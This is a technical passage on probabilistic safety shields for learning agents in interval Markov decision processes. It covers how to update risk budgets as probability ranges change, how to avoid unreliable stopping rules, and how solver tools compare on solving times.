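Unlike Heck's shield, which is built from logs, the budget shield can switch to the new ranges mid-run, because it has already divided the allowed risk among the possible next states. As long as the true probabilities lie inside both the old and the new ranges, the expected budget still never rises. The chance of failure is therefore at most the limit $p$ plus the chance that some range does not contain its true probability.

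A threshold shield can reuse old values in the same way. If the program has stored the worst-case safety for the next $h-1$ steps, one sweep with the new ranges gives a valid lower bound on $Q_h(s,a)$ for every action. The bound is looser than one from a full recomputation because the later steps still use the old ranges.

### When the old values no longer hold

If the new ranges don't lie inside the old ones, one sweep is enough to check whether $\beta$ still satisfies the inequality. It does if no value rises, and otherwise it doesn't. For example, a few unlucky slips might raise the Clopper-Pearson limit for a slow step from 0.001 to 0.0015. The sweep then raises $\beta$ in the tenth cell from 0.10% to 0.15%, so $\beta$ no longer satisfies the inequality.

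If the sweeps continue from there, the values approach the true worst case from below, so stopping early would understate the risk. The designer can instead guess a higher $\beta$ and check it with one sweep. Here, multiplying the old values by 1.5 passes the check and gives a first-cell risk of 1.493%, slightly above the exact 1.490%.

The effect of an expert's mistake depends on the action. If data show that fast steps slip more often than the expert's limit of 0.005, the corridor's $\beta$ remains valid because it does not depend on fast steps. The shield is no longer valid, though, because its spending rule would still allow ten of them. The designer must replace the fast range at once, even in the middle of a run. If the expert was wrong about slow steps, $\beta$ is also invalid, and the corrected unavoidable risk may be too high for any budget shield.

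If the floor changes, the one-sweep check can be misleading even when it passes. It tests only whether $\beta$ agrees with the ranges, and it will always pass if the designer keeps intersecting new ranges with old ones.

A restart can also get stuck above the true risk. Suppose the robot can wait in a bay beside the corridor, and the expert at first allowed a tiny chance of slipping there. Waiting forever would then end in a fall, so the safest plan is to leave, at a risk of 3%. If an inspection later shows that the robot cannot slip in the bay, the unavoidable risk there drops to zero. But each sweep compares the 3% risk of leaving with the bay's own old value, also 3%, and returns 3% again. The shield stays sound but is too strict. Using the graph to find every state where the agent can stay safe forever, and setting $\beta$ to zero there before the restart, fixes this. The sweeps then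 converge to the exact value, as long as every possible transition has a positive lower bound.

### When to update and which states to recompute

With Hoeffding's rule, 10% more data narrows a range by less than 5%, while doubling the data narrows it by 29%, so it makes sense to recompute the shield only when a count has doubled, as Schnitzer and colleagues do. In the corridor with a uniform floor, a million steps at each speed would trigger about forty recomputations, compared with two thousand for an update every 1,000 steps.

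Doubling also wastes less of the allowed error. Suppose the designer divides a 5% allowed error among the successive estimates, using the earlier shares $6/(\pi^2 i^2)$. After a million samples, doubling has reached about the twentieth estimate, while updating every 1,000 samples has reached the thousandth, which gets a far smaller share. The thousandth estimate's Hoeffding range is then about a third wider for the same data.

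In a model with thousands of separate counts, some count doubles often, and recomputing the whole model each time takes a lot of computation. Schnitzer's group tested repeated updates on models with 99 to 5,139 states, although their largest model for a single solution has 1.7 million. Brorholt's fixed schedule is easier to plan, but the experiments with update delays showed that the best update interval differs between environments.

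Incremental verification recomputes only the states affected by the new bounds. This is sound for $\beta$ because updating a single state also preserves the inequality. The updated state satisfies it by construction, and lowering that state's value cannot break the inequality at the states that lead to it. A program can therefore start with the states whose ranges have changed, and move on to the states that lead to them only where a value has dropped noticeably. If data narrow the slow range in the seventh cell alone, the program updates cells seven to one and leaves the last three unchanged.

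Shared parameters reduce this saving, because if one slip chance applies to the whole floor, every new sample changes every cell. But they help with another shortcut, merging states that behave alike before solving the model. Hashemi and colleagues do this for interval models, in time that grows polynomially with the model's size but exponentially with the number of uncertain choices at a state. They found in a case study that this number can be small in large models, and merging made the model substantially smaller. If the program learns a separate range for each state, however, states that matched may differ after an update, so the designer has to redo the merging.

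For parametric models, the linear programs behind the tightest approximation by Schnitzer's group already start from the previous sweep's solution (a warm start). Even so, the largest aircraft model took 4,464 seconds, compared with 688 for pooled ranges, and all three rover models exceeded two hours. Only the limits $l_f$ and $u_f$ change between updates, so the multipliers from the old solution, like $\lambda$, $b$ and $c$ in the dual encoding of Huynh's group, still give a valid bound, with no need to solve the programs again.

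### Stopping rules

Many programs stop when a sweep changes no value by more than a small amount, such as one in a million, which can give a wrong answer. Suppose a machine finishes its job with probability 0.0000001 per step and fails with the same probability, so it eventually fails half the time. Starting from a risk of zero, the first sweep changes the value by only 0.0000001, so the program stops and returns a risk of 0.0000001 instead of 0.5.

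Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, found that PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl both used stopping rules that don't guarantee a bound on the error. Their own method treats the agent and the adversary as players in a game and uses rules from game theory that bound the remaining error at any point in the calculation. Earlier methods listed every corner of the uncertainty set as a move in the game, which can take exponential space. The new method computes the adversary's best move when needed and solves models with a million states in under a minute.

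When the agent minimises a total, as a shield does with risk, their efficient method with a reliable stopping rule requires certainty about which transitions are possible. If some lower bounds are zero and others are not, a designer must choose between the slower method of writing out the game and a fast method without a reliable stopping rule. Giving every listed transition a tiny positive lower bound, as is usual, avoids this choice.

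A budget shield can also use an unreliable solver safely if the designer checks the result with one extra sweep, because the inequality doesn't depend on how the program found $\beta$. For the machine, that sweep would double the computed risk and expose the error. IntervalMDP.jl can calculate with exact fractions, so the designer could compute $\beta$ quickly with rounded numbers and do only the final sweep exactly. If rounding makes the check fail slightly, raising $\beta$ a little will often fix it.

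### What current software can handle

PRISM and Storm, another general-purpose program for probabilistic models, both solve interval MDPs. According to the survey by Suilen's group, PRISM gives users more help in writing such models, while Storm has better support for parametric ones. IntervalMDP.jl is designed for speed, and Mathiesen and colleagues found it two to four times faster on average than PRISM and another tool, bmdp-tool, on an ordinary processor. On a graphics processor, it was faster by orders of magnitude for the larger models. A sweep runs well on a graphics processor because the program can solve the adversary's problem for every state and action at the same time.

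Schnitzer's results from PRISM show how much solving times vary, here for the pooled ranges:

| Model | States | Transitions | Solving time | Seconds per million transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, 150 rounds | 93,825 | 817,943 | 19 s | 24 |
| Aircraft, 200 by 40 | 294,458 | 4,285,228 | 645 s | 151 |
| Mars rover, 125 by 125 | 1,749,083 | 9,591,771 | 2,150 s | 224 |
| Customer engagement, 1,000 levels | 19,994 | 59,962 | 69 s | 1,151 |

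The engagement model is the smallest but takes nearly fifty times as long to solve per transition as the betting game, probably because its runs can last much longer in the worst case. A designer should therefore time one full solution before choosing an update schedule. For the rover, twenty full recomputations would take about twelve hours.

Policy iteration might need less work than repeated sweeps because it solves the adversary's problem less often. Suilen's group reports that it seems to be the preferred method for robust MDPs, but knows of no extensive experiment that confirms this. For interval models, the advantage may be small because the adversary's problem only requires sorting. Policy iteration can also start from the old safest policy to reuse earlier work. But in the method of Asadi's group, the search for the adversary's best reply approaches a policy's worst-case cost from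 below, so the designer can stop safely only after completing an evaluation.
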